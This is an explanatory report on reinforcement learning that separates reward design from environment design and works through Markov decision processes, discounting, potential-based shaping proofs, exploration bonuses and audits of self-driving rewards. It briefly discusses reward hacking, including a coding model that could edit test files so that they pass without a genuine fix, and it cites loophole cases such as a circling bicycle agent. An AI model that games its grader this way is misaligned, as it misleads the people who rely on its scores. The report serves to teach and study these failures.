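# Reward design and environment design in reinforcement learning

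## What counts as the reward and what counts as the environment

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, its surroundings change, and it receives a number called the reward. A learning algorithm then adjusts the agent so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. Researchers use reinforcement learning to train robots and game-playing programs, and since OpenAI's o1 model they have used it heavily to train language models on mathematics, programming and office work.

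Anyone who sets up reinforcement learning has to decide what to reward and what environment to put the agent in. Much of the theory treats these as separate decisions, and whether they are separate now matters commercially. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in the industry for the research organisation Epoch AI in 2026. They describe a market in which companies sell training environments to AI laboratories, commonly for $200 to $2,000 per task. The program that does the scoring is usually sold with the environment.

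### The training loop as a mathematical object

The standard account of the loop comes from Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's main textbook. Its third chapter, *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, divides time into steps. At each step, the agent receives a representation of the current state and picks an action. One step later, it receives a reward and enters a new state. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions.

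Researchers write this down as a Markov decision process, or MDP. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, use a version with six components:

- S, the set of states;
- A, the set of actions;
- T, the transition dynamics, which give the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- D₀, the distribution of starting states;
- γ (gamma), the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1;
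- r, the reward function, which assigns a number to each move from s to s′ by way of a.

"Markov" means the probabilities for the next step depend only on the present state and action. The agent tries to maximise the expected return, the sum r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at the tenth step adds 0.9⁹, or about 0.39, to the return. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return.

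A Markov decision process (MDP) without its reward function r still has states, actions and consequences, but no goal. It is usually written MDP\R, where the backslash means "without". Such processes come up mostly in inverse reinforcement learning, where a researcher tries to infer the reward behind an expert's observed behaviour. *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) uses M for the process without a reward and M ∪ r for the process with r added. The same M can be combined with many different rewards. In *Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning*, White (2016) gives the example of an office where one agent has to reach the kitchen and another the conference room. The corridors and possible movements are the same for both agents, and only the reward differs.

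The reward and the environment are less separate than the notation suggests. A reward function takes states and actions as inputs, so the designer must define those first. A reward has an optimal policy only in combination with an environment, as M ∪ r. A policy doesn't determine a unique reward either because, as Sutton and Barto note, many rewards make the same policy optimal. In a task that never ends, for example, a constant reward makes every policy optimal.

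### What a designer can change

A designer can change the scale, sign, timing and density of the reward, and can build it from several parts.

Multiplying every reward by ten doesn't change the ranking of policies, but it does make the learning algorithm's corrections larger. Booth and colleagues speculate that large rewards combined with a high learning rate (the setting that governs the size of each correction) may keep an algorithm from stabilizing within a fixed amount of training.

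Whether the sign of the rewards matters depends on whether episodes end. An episode is one self-contained attempt, such as a game or a trip through a maze. In a task that runs forever, adding a constant c to every reward adds c/(1 − γ) to the value of every state, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. The proof is an exercise in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. The next exercise is about a maze, where the constant does matter. If the agent receives −1 for each step until it escapes, with no discounting, a ten-step route returns −10 and a twenty-step route −20, so the shorter route is better. If we add 2 to every reward, the routes return +10 and +20, and the best policy is to stay in the maze, because the agent receives the constant only until the episode ends.

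A sparse reward arrives rarely, often only at the end of an attempt, as when a chess player gets +1 for winning, −1 for losing and 0 for every move before that. A dense reward arrives at many steps, like a reward given to a walking robot at each moment in proportion to its forward motion. Density depends only partly on the reward function. A reward of 1 at a maze's exit is very sparse for a beginner who starts in the far corner and much less sparse for one who starts two steps from the exit. Barber and Denain's interviewees deal with sparse rewards in language models through their choice of tasks. They want a pass rate (the share of a model's attempts that succeed) of at least 2 to 3 per cent, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts, and they can reach it by choosing easier tasks, without changing the scoring rule.

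Many rewards are sums. Isaac Lab's *Task Design Workflows*, a page of documentation for robot-simulation software, defines a reward for balancing a pole on a moving cart. It adds 1 for each step on which the attempt continues and subtracts 2 for failure. It also subtracts the square of the pole's deviation from upright, 0.01 times the speed of the cart and 0.005 times the speed at which the pole swings. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a shift in language-model training from rewarding only correct outcomes to using mixtures of rewards. One system combines a reward for the answer with a reward for the required format and a penalty for repetition, and others penalize unnecessary searches or tool calls.

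Designing the environment means choosing what the agent can do, what it observes, what its actions cause, where it starts and, for language models, what instructions it reads. Each choice has many options. For example, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that an agent on a computer might see plain terminal output, structured data or screenshots. Plain text works with any language model but loses the screen's layout, while screenshots keep the layout but require a model that can process images.

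### The discount factor and the end of an episode

The discount factor and the rule for ending an episode are hard to classify as part of either the reward or the environment. The discount factor is defined in the MDP alongside the dynamics, but it only weights rewards. The rule for ending an episode seems to belong to the environment because it describes events such as a game ending or a robot falling, but it also determines which rewards the agent can still collect.

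White treats discounting and termination as part of the task rather than the environment. In her scheme, the environment consists only of states, actions and transition probabilities. The task is defined on top of it and contains the reward, a discount that can differ between transitions, a set of policies to consider and a weighting of how much each state matters. To end an episode, the designer sets the discount to zero on the final transition and lets the agent move straight back to the start. Rewards after that transition are multiplied by zero, so they don't count toward the episode's return. The textbook method gets the same return by adding a state to the environment that the agent never leaves and where all rewards are zero.

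White's taxi experiment shows that the choice of discount can change behaviour. A taxi in a grid world must collect a passenger and drive to a destination. Each step gives a reward of −1, except a successful pickup or drop-off, and turning adds a small penalty, which doubles with the passenger on board. White varied the discount at pickup while keeping the grid and rewards the same. With a discount of 0.1, the policy approached the passenger from a direction that reduced turns later, and the trip scored −7.7. With a discount of 0, which treats the pickup as an ending, the policy made fewer turns on the way to the passenger but more afterwards, and the trip scored −8.

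Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, reaches a similar position from decision theory, treating the discount as an expression of what the designer values. He starts from seven axioms of rational choice over time and derives a discount that may depend on the state and action and may sometimes exceed 1, as long as there is still discounting in the long run.

Practitioners often treat the discount factor, γ, as a tuning parameter rather than as an expression of what they value or a fact about the world. According to *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a lower discount factor generally makes training with neural networks more stable, even when the real objective includes no discounting. Booth and colleagues also observe that γ is formally part of the environment but that people choose it to suit the algorithm.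 Sutton and Barto describe a study of simulated gliders in which the researchers measured success by the altitude gained per episode and tuned γ to increase it. The altitude gained rose with γ and peaked at γ = 0.99.

Notation differs on whether the discount factor is grouped with the reward. *Stochastic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) drops both when it forms MDP\R. Booth and colleagues write MDP\r when only the reward is missing and MDP\⟨γ, r⟩ when both are, because they asked experts to choose both. This report treats episode endings as part of the environment, since a simulator or a time limit normally enforces them, and mentions the discount factor separately where it matters.

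### Who puts the reward where

In textbook usage the reward is part of the environment. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* treats anything the agent cannot change at will as outside the agent. The reward calculation must be outside because it defines the agent's task, even if it runs on a chip inside the robot. The chapter's basic formula gives a single joint probability for the next state and the next reward, and in common software one call to the environment likewise returns both an observation and a reward. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* also treats the reward signal as part of environment design, listing it as one of four "orthogonal" axes with observations, actions and episode structure. "Orthogonal" is too strong, because the same shift in the maze's rewards can be harmless or ruinous depending on the episode structure.

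People who build environments for language models define these terms differently. Barber and Denain define an environment as the set of actions a model can take plus the surrounding context that determines their effects, such as a file system or a simulated website. They define a task as a prompt plus a grader, the program or model that scores the attempt. The reward and the instructions are therefore part of the task rather than the environment. Barber and Denain add that the terms are not standardised, and that in the older usage a "task" is just a particular starting state.

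Robotics software can define the reward separately from the rest of the environment or together with it. In Isaac Lab's manager-based workflow, the reward terms and their weights have their own configuration class, so team members can each write a reward and swap it in without changing the robot or its sensors. In the direct workflow, one class contains the observations, resets and reward. This class is harder to take apart, but it runs faster and suits logic that is hard to split into separate components. Even in the manager-based workflow, the pole-balancing reward depends on another part of the configuration, because it includes a penalty for failure and failure is defined there.

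Cases are easier to compare when we separate the reward number from everything else. Below, the reward therefore includes the grader, whoever supplies it, and the task environment is everything else the agent acts in, including the prompt. In one of Barber and Denain's examples, a language model receives a code repository, frozen at a particular commit (a saved version), in which some tests fail because of a bug. The model has to fix the bug, and the grader runs the tests.

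| Part of the set-up | Side of the line | A change the designer could make |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt describing the bug | Environment: instructions | Tell the model not to edit the tests |
| Repository at the chosen commit | Environment: starting state | Pick an easier bug |
| Commands and tools | Environment: actions | Add a debugger |
| Terminal output | Environment: observations | Shorten long error logs |
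| Operating system and installed packages | Environment: dynamics | Cut off internet access |
| Limit on the number of steps | Environment: episode ending | Allow more steps |
| Test run and resulting score | Reward | Pay for each test passed instead of all or nothing |

Test files are hard to classify as either reward or environment. If they sit in the repository, the model can read them, so they are part of what it observes as well as part of the grader. If the model can also edit them, it can change how the reward is calculated, which the textbook's rule is meant to exclude. That opens one route to reward hacking, which means earning a high reward without doing what the designer intended. The reward can also differ from the true task metric, which is what the designer cares about. Here the designer wants a good repair, but the reward only records that the tests passed. One researcher told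 Barber and Denain that many solutions will pass a given set of tests, while some are better engineering than others.

### What to achieve and how to achieve it

Sutton and Barto advise that the reward should convey "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". A chess program should receive reward only for winning. If it also receives reward for capturing pieces, it may learn to capture them even when doing so loses the game. Designers can instead put knowledge about how to win into the agent's initial policy or its initial estimates of how promising each position is.

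Designers seldom follow this advice. Booth and colleagues point out that a reward that exactly matches the true task metric is often sparse, and an agent that has never succeeded learns nothing from a reward for success. *RF-Agent* (2026), which describes a system that uses language models to write reward functions, calls dense rewards crucial for guiding learning in tasks such as walking and handling objects. So designers add rewards for progress, watch what the agent learns, adjust the numbers and train again. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 expert practitioners and found that 92 per cent had arrived at their most recent reward by trial and error. Even the textbook departs from its own advice when it adds a bonus that grows with the number of time steps to one agent's reward to make it explore.

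The distinction between what the agent should achieve and how it should achieve it is also less sharp than the chess example suggests. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes a robot arm that earns +1 for each object it places and receives a small penalty for jerky motion. The penalty is part of the goal if the designer wants smooth movement for its own sake, but part of the method if smoothness is only a means to placing more objects. The reward formula is the same in both cases.

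Sutton and Barto allow an exception when an agent has limited time, information or computing power, because it may come closer to the designer's goal by pursuing a different one. They use taste as an example. Animals cannot measure the nutritional value of most foods, so they evolved a liking for certain flavours, which worked well enough in the environment where it evolved but can do harm in others. Whether a substitute reward is good therefore depends on the environment. Potential-based shaping is safer because it adds a reward of a restricted mathematical form that leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Designers can also keep the original reward and start the agent on easier versions of the task.

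### Three questions to ask of any change

Whether a change alters the optimal policy depends only on the MDP, so in principle it can be determined mathematically, without any training. For example, adding 2 to every reward in the maze alters the optimal policy, but multiplying all rewards by ten does not.

Whether a change alters how fast the agent learns depends on the learning algorithm, its settings, and what the agent can already do, so finding out usually takes experiments. In a maze, for example, moving the start closer to the exit can speed up learning even when the best route from every square stays the same.

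*From Trainee to Trainer* (2026), in which a language model redesigns the generator of its own training environments, assumes that the environment strongly affects how well the model generalises, because it determines which behaviours and failures the model meets in training. The reward alone cannot determine how a policy generalises. If the exit is in the north-east corner of every training maze, a policy that looks for the exit and a policy that heads north-east can earn the same return. The difference shows only when the exit is somewhere else.

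## The bicycle that circled: reward changes that are safe in every environment

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. It collected reward during the half or so of each lap when it was heading towards the goal, and lost nothing during the rest.

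The reward for approaching the goal was a shaping reward, an extra reward added to guide learning, and it changed which behaviour was best. A year later, Ng, Harada and Russell showed in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999) which shaping rewards can never do this, whatever the environment's transition dynamics.

### The circle in numbers

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides on the 1999 paper, simplifies the bicycle problem to four squares in a row, with the goal beyond the fourth. Each step between squares gives a reward of −1, the step into the goal gives 100, and there is no discounting. An agent that walks straight from square 1 to the goal gets a return of −3 + 100 = 97. A step forward and back again gives a total reward of −2.

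Suppose the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each forward step between squares. A forward step now earns +2 and a backward step still earns −1, so the agent gains 1 each time it goes forward and back. The straight walk earns 106. An agent that shuttles between squares 1 and 2 passes that total after 107 loops, so if nothing limits the number of steps, it can always earn more by shuttling than by finishing.

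The alternative is to give each square a number, called its potential, and reward the agent for the change in potential. Klassen uses 0, 3, 6 and 9 for the four squares and 9 for the goal. The agent still gains 3 for a forward step between squares, but it now loses 3 for a backward step.

| | Original reward | Bonus for forward steps | Change in potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step forward | −1 | +2 | +2 |
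| One step back | −1 | −1 | −4 |
| Forward and back | −2 | +1 | −2 |
| Straight from square 1 to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |

With potentials, the agent loses 2 reward each time it goes around the loop, as it did before shaping. The agent still gets an immediate +2 for each step in the right direction.

Whether the plain bonus does harm depends on the rest of the task. With a discount factor of 0.99, looping forever is worth about 51 and walking to the goal about 103, so the bonus doesn't change the best policy. With 0.999, looping is worth about 501 and walking to the goal about 106, so looping becomes the best policy. If the agent could only move forward or wait, the bonus would be harmless at any discount factor. A designer has to check all this when using the plain bonus, but not when using potentials.

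### The theorem and its proof

In the general form, the designer picks any function Φ that assigns a potential to each state. When the agent moves from s to s′, the shaping reward is

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the task's discount factor. Ng and colleagues proved that a policy is optimal for the shaped reward r + F if and only if it is optimal for the original reward r.

Adding up the shaping rewards along a path shows why. The first step contributes γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). The second, discounted once, contributes γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁). The two Φ(s₁) terms cancel, and the same happens at every later state, so after T steps only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. In a task that goes on forever, with γ below 1 and bounded potentials, γᵀΦ(s_T) approaches zero as T grows. Shaping then adds −Φ(s₀) to the return of every policy, and the agent cannot influence where it starts.

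Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that a loop can still give a positive shaping reward. Take γ = 0.9 and a state with a potential of −10. An agent that stays there receives 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = +1 at every step. Over an endless future, the discounted sum of these rewards is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. An agent that goes straight to a goal with a potential of 0 receives 0.9 × 0 + 10 = 10 in one step. Staying therefore gives no more total shaping reward than leaving, although it spreads the reward over many steps.

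The full proof uses Q-values. Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Let V(s) be the highest Q-value available in s. The Bellman equation relates the value of an action to the value of the state it leads to:

Q(s, a) = E[ r + γV(s′) ]

Here E is the average over the possible next states s′. The derivation, which Klassen sets out in full, takes three steps.

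1. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides: Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[ r + γV(s′) ] − Φ(s).
2. Add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the average: Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[ r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ(V(s′) − Φ(s′)) ].
3. Replace γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) with F: Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[ r + F + γ(V(s′) − Φ(s′)) ].

The last line has the form of a Bellman equation for a task with reward r + F, in which Q(s, a) − Φ(s) plays the part of the Q-value and V(s′) − Φ(s′) is the highest such value in s′. The Bellman equation has only one solution, so the Q-values of the shaped task, written Q′, must be

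Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

The reward change subtracts the same amount, Φ(s), from the value of every action in a state, so the ranking of the actions stays the same. The transition probabilities determine the average E, but the algebra holds for any average, so the proof doesn't depend on them.

We can check the result by hand in the row of squares. Without discounting, only differences between potentials matter, so we can subtract 9 from all of them, which gives the goal a potential of 0 and square 2 a potential of −6. Before shaping, going forward from square 2 was worth 98 and going back was worth 96. Shaping raises both values by 6, to 104 and 102, so going forward is still better by 2.

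The same identity holds for the value of any fixed policy, so a policy that falls 0.1 short of the optimum under the shaped reward also falls 0.1 short under the original. This matters because training rarely reaches the exact optimum.

### Why no other added reward is safe everywhere

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If a shaping reward is not a difference of potentials, it can make a suboptimal policy look best "unless further assumptions are made about the underlying MDP".

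The reasoning is simplest without discounting. If an added reward is not a difference of potentials, then two routes between the same pair of states must have different total bonuses. We can then build an environment where the agent must choose between them, with an original reward that slightly favours the route with the smaller bonus, so that adding the bonus reverses the choice. With the bicycle, one route is a lap of the circle and the other is staying put, and both begin and end in the same place.

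Bahrpeyma warns that this converse does not mean every useful shaping reward must come from a potential. Other bonuses may be harmless in a particular environment, as the forward bonus is when the agent cannot step back. But a designer who does not know the dynamics can rely only on adding potential differences and multiplying all rewards by a positive number.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, catalogued the further reward changes that preserve behaviour when the dynamics are known. They wanted to know how much a learning algorithm can infer about a person's reward from demonstrations or comparisons. If two rewards produce the same behaviour, an algorithm can't tell from that behaviour which one the person has, so they had to identify every change to a reward that leaves behaviour the same.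 Other researchers have since used such invariances to build measures of the distance between two rewards.

| Change to the reward | Does it preserve optimal policies? | Must the designer know the dynamics? |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply all rewards by a positive constant | Yes | No |
| Add a difference of potentials | Yes | No, only the discount and the terminal states |
| Move reward between an action's possible next states, keeping its expected reward the same | Yes | Yes, the exact probabilities |
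| Change the reward for impossible transitions | Yes | Yes, which transitions can happen |
| Change the reward for transitions the agent can never reach | Yes, in the states it can reach | Yes, and also the starting states |
| Make any change that leaves the same actions optimal in every state | Yes, by definition | Yes |
| Stretch the rewards unevenly, keeping their order and keeping zero at zero | Not in general | No, but the result is unsafe |

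Moving reward from one possible next state to another can leave an action's average reward unchanged, but only for particular transition probabilities. Suppose an action leads to state A or state B with equal probability and earns 2 either way. A designer could change the reward to 4 for A and 0 for B, and the action would still earn 2 on average. If someone then alters the environment so that the action leads to A 90 per cent of the time, it averages 3.6 under the new reward but still 2 under the old one. The action may now look better than alternatives that are superior under the original reward.

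Skalse and colleagues also give an exact test for whether a new reward preserves the optimal policies of an old one. Some function Ψ must give each state s a new value Ψ(s) such that, under the new reward, every action that was optimal in s is worth exactly Ψ(s) and every other action is worth less. This condition covers all the safe changes in a given environment, but it helps little in designing a reward, because a designer who knows which actions are optimal has already solved the task.

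Stretching rewards unevenly can change which behavior is best, even when it keeps the individual rewards in the same order, because an agent adds rewards up. Suppose one route earns a reward of 2 twice and another earns 3 once. The first route is better, by 4 to 3. If we square every reward, the totals become 8 and 9, and the second route is better.

Multiplying every reward by ten is safe for an agent that always takes the best action, but many agents choose partly at random, favouring better actions. In one standard version, the Boltzmann-rational policy, an action's probability rises exponentially with its advantage over the others, so scaling up the reward makes the agent choose the best action more often. Potential-based shaping doesn't change the agent's behaviour, because it preserves the differences between actions. Skalse and colleagues prove the same for policies that maximise reward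 plus a bonus for randomness, a common objective in training with neural networks.

### What the potential may depend on

The proof assumes that Φ is a fixed function of the state and that the cancellation still holds when the episode ends. Both can fail in practice.

When an episode ends after T steps, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) remains in the return. Suppose an undiscounted maze has two exits. Exit A gives a reward of 1 and has potential 0, while exit B gives no reward and has potential 5. Shaping adds 5 more to a route through B than to a route through A, so B becomes the better exit. The usual remedy is to set the potential of every terminal state to zero. Bahrpeyma credits Grześ (2017) with showing that a learner can otherwise converge to a different solution. A designer who learns the potential from data has to set these terminal values to zero, since training will not necessarily do so.

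Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, note that the potential must also be zero when training cuts an episode off after a fixed number of steps. So even here, the designer can't completely isolate the reward from the environment, because they have to know where episodes end.

Undiscounted tasks need a further condition, because an endless sum of rewards may have no finite value. In Klassen's version of the theorem, every policy must eventually reach a final state from which no further reward is available. The row of squares doesn't meet this condition, because an agent can move back and forth forever. It would if each step had a small chance of ending the episode.

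A designer may also want the potential to change during training, for instance as the agent's estimates improve. Devlin and Kudenko (2012) showed that this is safe if the shaping reward uses the potential in force when the agent leaves a state and the potential in force when it arrives at the next one:

F = γΦ at arrival(s′) − Φ at departure(s)

The potential at one arrival is also the potential at the next departure, so the terms still cancel. Bahrpeyma describes how common training software can break this pairing. Many algorithms keep a replay buffer, a store of past transitions that they train on repeatedly. If the software updates the arrival potential in a stored transition but keeps the old departure potential, the terms no longer cancel. Recomputing both with the current potential restores the form of ordinary shaping. But the potential will change again before the next recomputation,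 so the agent learns a series of tasks, each shaped by a different potential.

If a potential depends on the agent's own policy, value estimates or stored experience, the theorem applies only to a larger process whose state includes whatever the potential depends on. Bahrpeyma argues that a result about this larger process does not establish that the original task keeps its optimal policies, even though people call both results "invariance".

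Potentials that depend on the action cause trouble more directly. With Φ(s, a), the amount subtracted from the Q-value differs between actions, so their ranking can change unless the agent corrects for this when it chooses an action. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) recounts a mistake of this kind. In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues published a method for converting any reward that depends on the current state and action into a potential that depends on the state, action and time. In 2022, Behboudian and colleagues showed that the conversion can change the optimal policy.

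### Shaping as a choice of starting values

If potential-based shaping doesn't change the best policy, it can only help by changing how the agent learns it. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that for agents that keep a table of Q-values, shaping has the same effect as changing the initial Q-values.

His proof compares two Q-learning agents that go through the same experiences. The shaped agent starts with some table Q₀ and receives the shaping reward F. The unshaped agent receives only the original reward, but it starts with Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s). After each step, an agent adjusts one entry of its table by a fraction of its error, which is the difference between what it just learned and what it expected. For the shaped agent, the error is

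r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)

where max Q(s′, ·) is the highest entry for the next state. Before the first update, each entry in the unshaped agent's table is higher by the potential of its state. Its error is therefore

r + γ(max Q(s′, ·) + Φ(s′)) − (Q(s, a) + Φ(s))

Multiplying out the brackets gives the same expression. Both agents make the same correction, so their tables still differ by Φ after the update and, by induction, after every later one. An agent that picks actions by comparing the Q-values within a state will also behave the same way in both cases. This includes agents that always take the action with the highest Q-value, those that do so except for an occasional random move, and those that use the Boltzmann rule.

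Potential-based shaping thus gives the agent a first guess about how good each state is. For these agents, it is equivalent to following Sutton and Barto's advice to put knowledge about how to win into the agent's initial estimates. With enough experience of every action, a Q-learning agent corrects a bad first guess, which is another way to see why the shaping doesn't change the optimal policy. How long the correction takes depends on the guess and the environment.

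Wiewiora cites earlier work by Koenig and Simmons on tasks where the agent has to find a goal. If the initial Q-values are too low, the time the agent needs to find the goal even once may grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. If they are too high and the environment is deterministic, the time grows only polynomially, because an action's Q-value falls when the agent tries it, and the agent moves on to untried ones. A badly chosen potential can therefore slow learning greatly without changing the best policy.

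The equivalence does not extend to potentials that change during training, even when they leave the optimal policy unchanged. We also can't assume it holds for neural networks, where one update changes the estimates for many states at once, or for GRPO, which scores a language model's attempts against each other without a table of Q-values. Initial values are also hard to set in a neural network, which is one reason to keep using shaping rewards.

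### Choosing a potential that helps

The ideal potential seems to be V, the value of each state under optimal play. With this potential, every state in the shaped task has an optimal value of zero. Each optimal action earns an expected shaped reward of zero and each worse action earns less, so the agent only needs to look one step ahead. Ng and colleagues proposed approximating V for this reason.

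Klassen describes their test on a grid where a move succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise goes in a random direction. Each step gives a reward of -1. An agent moving toward the goal gets about 0.8 squares closer per step, so they estimated the value of a square as minus its distance from the goal divided by 0.8. In a harder grid, the agent had to collect numbered flags in order, and they based the potential on how many flags remained. In both cases, they used knowledge of the environment, including the goal's position and how often moves fail, but the guarantee that the best policy would stay the same didn't depend on that knowledge.

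Even a perfect potential can fail to help. Müller and Kudenko used V as the potential on a 25-by-25 grid, where the agent had to travel between opposite corners. When all Q-values started at −1 or 1, the agent had not converged after 100,000 training steps. When they started at 0, it converged quickly, though its performance took many more steps to settle.

This happens because of the first update. Suppose every Q-value starts at Q₀. The first time the agent tries an action, the action's Q-value rises if the shaped reward is above (1 − γ)Q₀ and falls if it is below. With γ = 0.95, which Müller and Kudenko used in their later grid experiments, the threshold is 0.05 if Q₀ is 1. An optimal action earns a shaped reward of 0, so its Q-value falls and the agent tries other actions. If Q₀ is −1, the threshold is −0.05. Far from the goal, a step in the wrong direction earns a shaped reward of about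 −0.009, so its Q-value rises and the agent tends to repeat the mistake.

Müller and Kudenko's remedy is to add a constant to the potential of every non-terminal state. This shifts every shaped reward by the same amount, except rewards for entering a terminal state, and the designer can choose the shift to match the initial Q-values and the original reward. In theory, the shift doesn't change the optimal policy. They tried three initial values and several shifts on a grid with a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. The potential ranked the squares perfectly in every run, but only the matching shift led to the optimal policy within 250,000 steps.

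The remedy worked less well when each step gave a reward of −1. With γ = 0.95 and Q-values starting at 0, the matching shift lowers the potentials by 20. The potential rises to zero when an episode ends, which gives a shaping reward of 19 to 20 even if the episode only ran out of time. Some runs got stuck returning to a square where the time limit had ended an earlier episode. Others converged very quickly.

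Müller and Kudenko found that the shift also matters for neural networks. In Mountain Car, a task where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, only two of the shifts they tried let the agent solve the task reliably. These are small, standard test problems, so we can't infer from them how large the effect is elsewhere. But they show that an agent can learn with one potential and fail to learn with another that has the same guarantees.

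Discounting creates a further problem for potentials that change gradually. If the potential is positive, the shaping reward γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) is negative whenever the agent's progress is too small. With γ = 0.99 and a current potential of 100, any gain of less than about 1.01 produces a negative reward. The theorem still holds, but the agent is wrongly penalized for moving in the right direction. Müller and Kudenko reduce the problem by making the potential grow exponentially.

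In *Shaping in Reinforcement Learning by Changing the Physics of the Problem*, Randløv (2000) later changed the environment itself to guide learning.

### Exploration bonuses in a hard game

Forbes and colleagues recently tested whether guarantees of this kind still hold in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where points are so rare that agents usually need an exploration bonus, an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. The bonus they used, Random Network Distillation, comes from training one neural network to match the output of a second network, whose random weights never change. The bonus is large when the match is poor, which tends to happen on screens the agent has seldom seen. It is not a difference of potentials, and agents trained with it tend to seek out danger in the game, a habit researchers call "dancing with skulls".

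Forbes and colleagues first tried three existing methods for making such a bonus safe. One of them, Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation, gives the bonus as usual and subtracts it all on the last step of the episode. With this method, the agent never scored a point. The amount subtracted has to make up for discounting, so with γ = 0.99 and an episode of 1,000 steps, a bonus of 1 on the first step becomes a penalty of about 23,000 on the last. The two cancel exactly when discounted back to the start, as the proof requires, but the learning algorithm still has to learn from the penalty at its full size.

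Generalized Reward Matching can take each bonus back sooner. The best version, which took it back one step later, still scored significantly lower than the plain bonus. Policy-Invariant Explicit Shaping fades the bonus out, here by the halfway point of training. Its agents did well at first, but got rapidly worse as the bonus approached zero and never recovered.

Forbes and colleagues then proposed a method that adjusts the bonus only when it would change which action is best. The agent estimates future game points and future bonuses separately. If the bonus would make an action that is worse in game points look at least as good, the method lowers the bonus just enough to prevent this. It raises the bonus if a good action would otherwise look bad. A version that phases in this correction during training scored significantly higher than the plain bonus (p = 0.038, with 20 runs of each).

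They also prove that some rewards that preserve the optimal policy are not differences of potentials, even under the broader definition of a potential used for exploration bonuses. This is consistent with the 1999 result, which concerns added rewards that must be safe under all dynamics. The new method adapts its correction to one environment, using value estimates the agent learns there. Its guarantee also requires those estimates to become accurate and the algorithm to settle on a policy that no small change would improve. The experiments cover a single game, and the comparison with the plain bonus is close to the usual threshold for statistical significance. The evidence that the older methods fail is stronger, except for Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation, which Forbes and colleagues ran only once in each of its two versions.

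## Driving rewards checked on paper: judging a reward function before training

Potential-based shaping preserves the best policies of the reward a designer starts with, even if that reward is bad. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) developed checks for faults in the starting reward itself, most of which don't require training an agent. They found faults in nearly all the published self-driving rewards they checked.

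### Nineteen papers and eight checks

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving. They included all 13 they could find at leading robotics and machine-learning venues, and six from respected venues that specialise in driving. They arbitrarily picked ten of the 19 for close study and wrote to the authors for missing details. Only one of the ten had fully described its reward, discount factor, episode endings and time step.

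| Check | Sign of trouble | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The reward encourages a way of driving rather than an outcome, with no guarantee that this is harmless | 13 of 19 clearly use shaping, and 2 more arguably do |
| Preference order | A trip that everyone considers worse has the higher return | 7 of 9 fail |
| Risk tolerance | Driving beats staying parked even at an unacceptable crash rate | 9 of 9 fail |
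| Learnable loopholes | Trained agents misbehave in a way the reward encourages | One example, no count |
| Missing attributes | The reward leaves out an outcome that matters | No count |
| Redundant attributes | Two parts of the reward measure the same outcome | No count |
| Trial-and-error design | The designers tuned the reward after watching agents learn | 8 of 8 who described their process |
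| Incomplete description | The paper omits part of the problem | 9 of 10 fail |

A reward that fails any of the first four checks has a fault, while failing any of the other four is only a warning. Two of the checks cover only nine of the ten papers because a collision appears to be impossible in the remaining paper's task.

Eight of the ten closely studied papers used shaping rewards, which encouraged cars to stay in the centre of the lane, overtake, steer straight or avoid changing lanes. This is usually good driving, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from an erratic driver. None of the eight papers separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed whether the shaping was safe.

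Deciding what counts as shaping takes judgement, and sometimes knowledge of the environment. One paper's reward function included a reward for keeping to the right-hand lane when it was free. Knox and colleagues couldn't classify this reward without knowing where the car would drive, because some US states legally require drivers to keep right.

The loophole check is the only one that starts from the behaviour of trained agents. For example, Jaritz and colleagues rewarded a car in a racing game for staying near the middle of the track, and reported that this was partly why the trained car missed the best racing line. To confirm a suspected loophole, a designer can take a trip that contains the bad behaviour, change it just enough to remove that behaviour, and compare the two returns.

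The checks for missing and redundant attributes only require reading the formula. If a reward counts progress but not passenger comfort, a car can brake and accelerate harshly without penalty. A reward that penalises both collisions and repair bills counts damage to the car twice.

### A crash, a parked car and a completed turn

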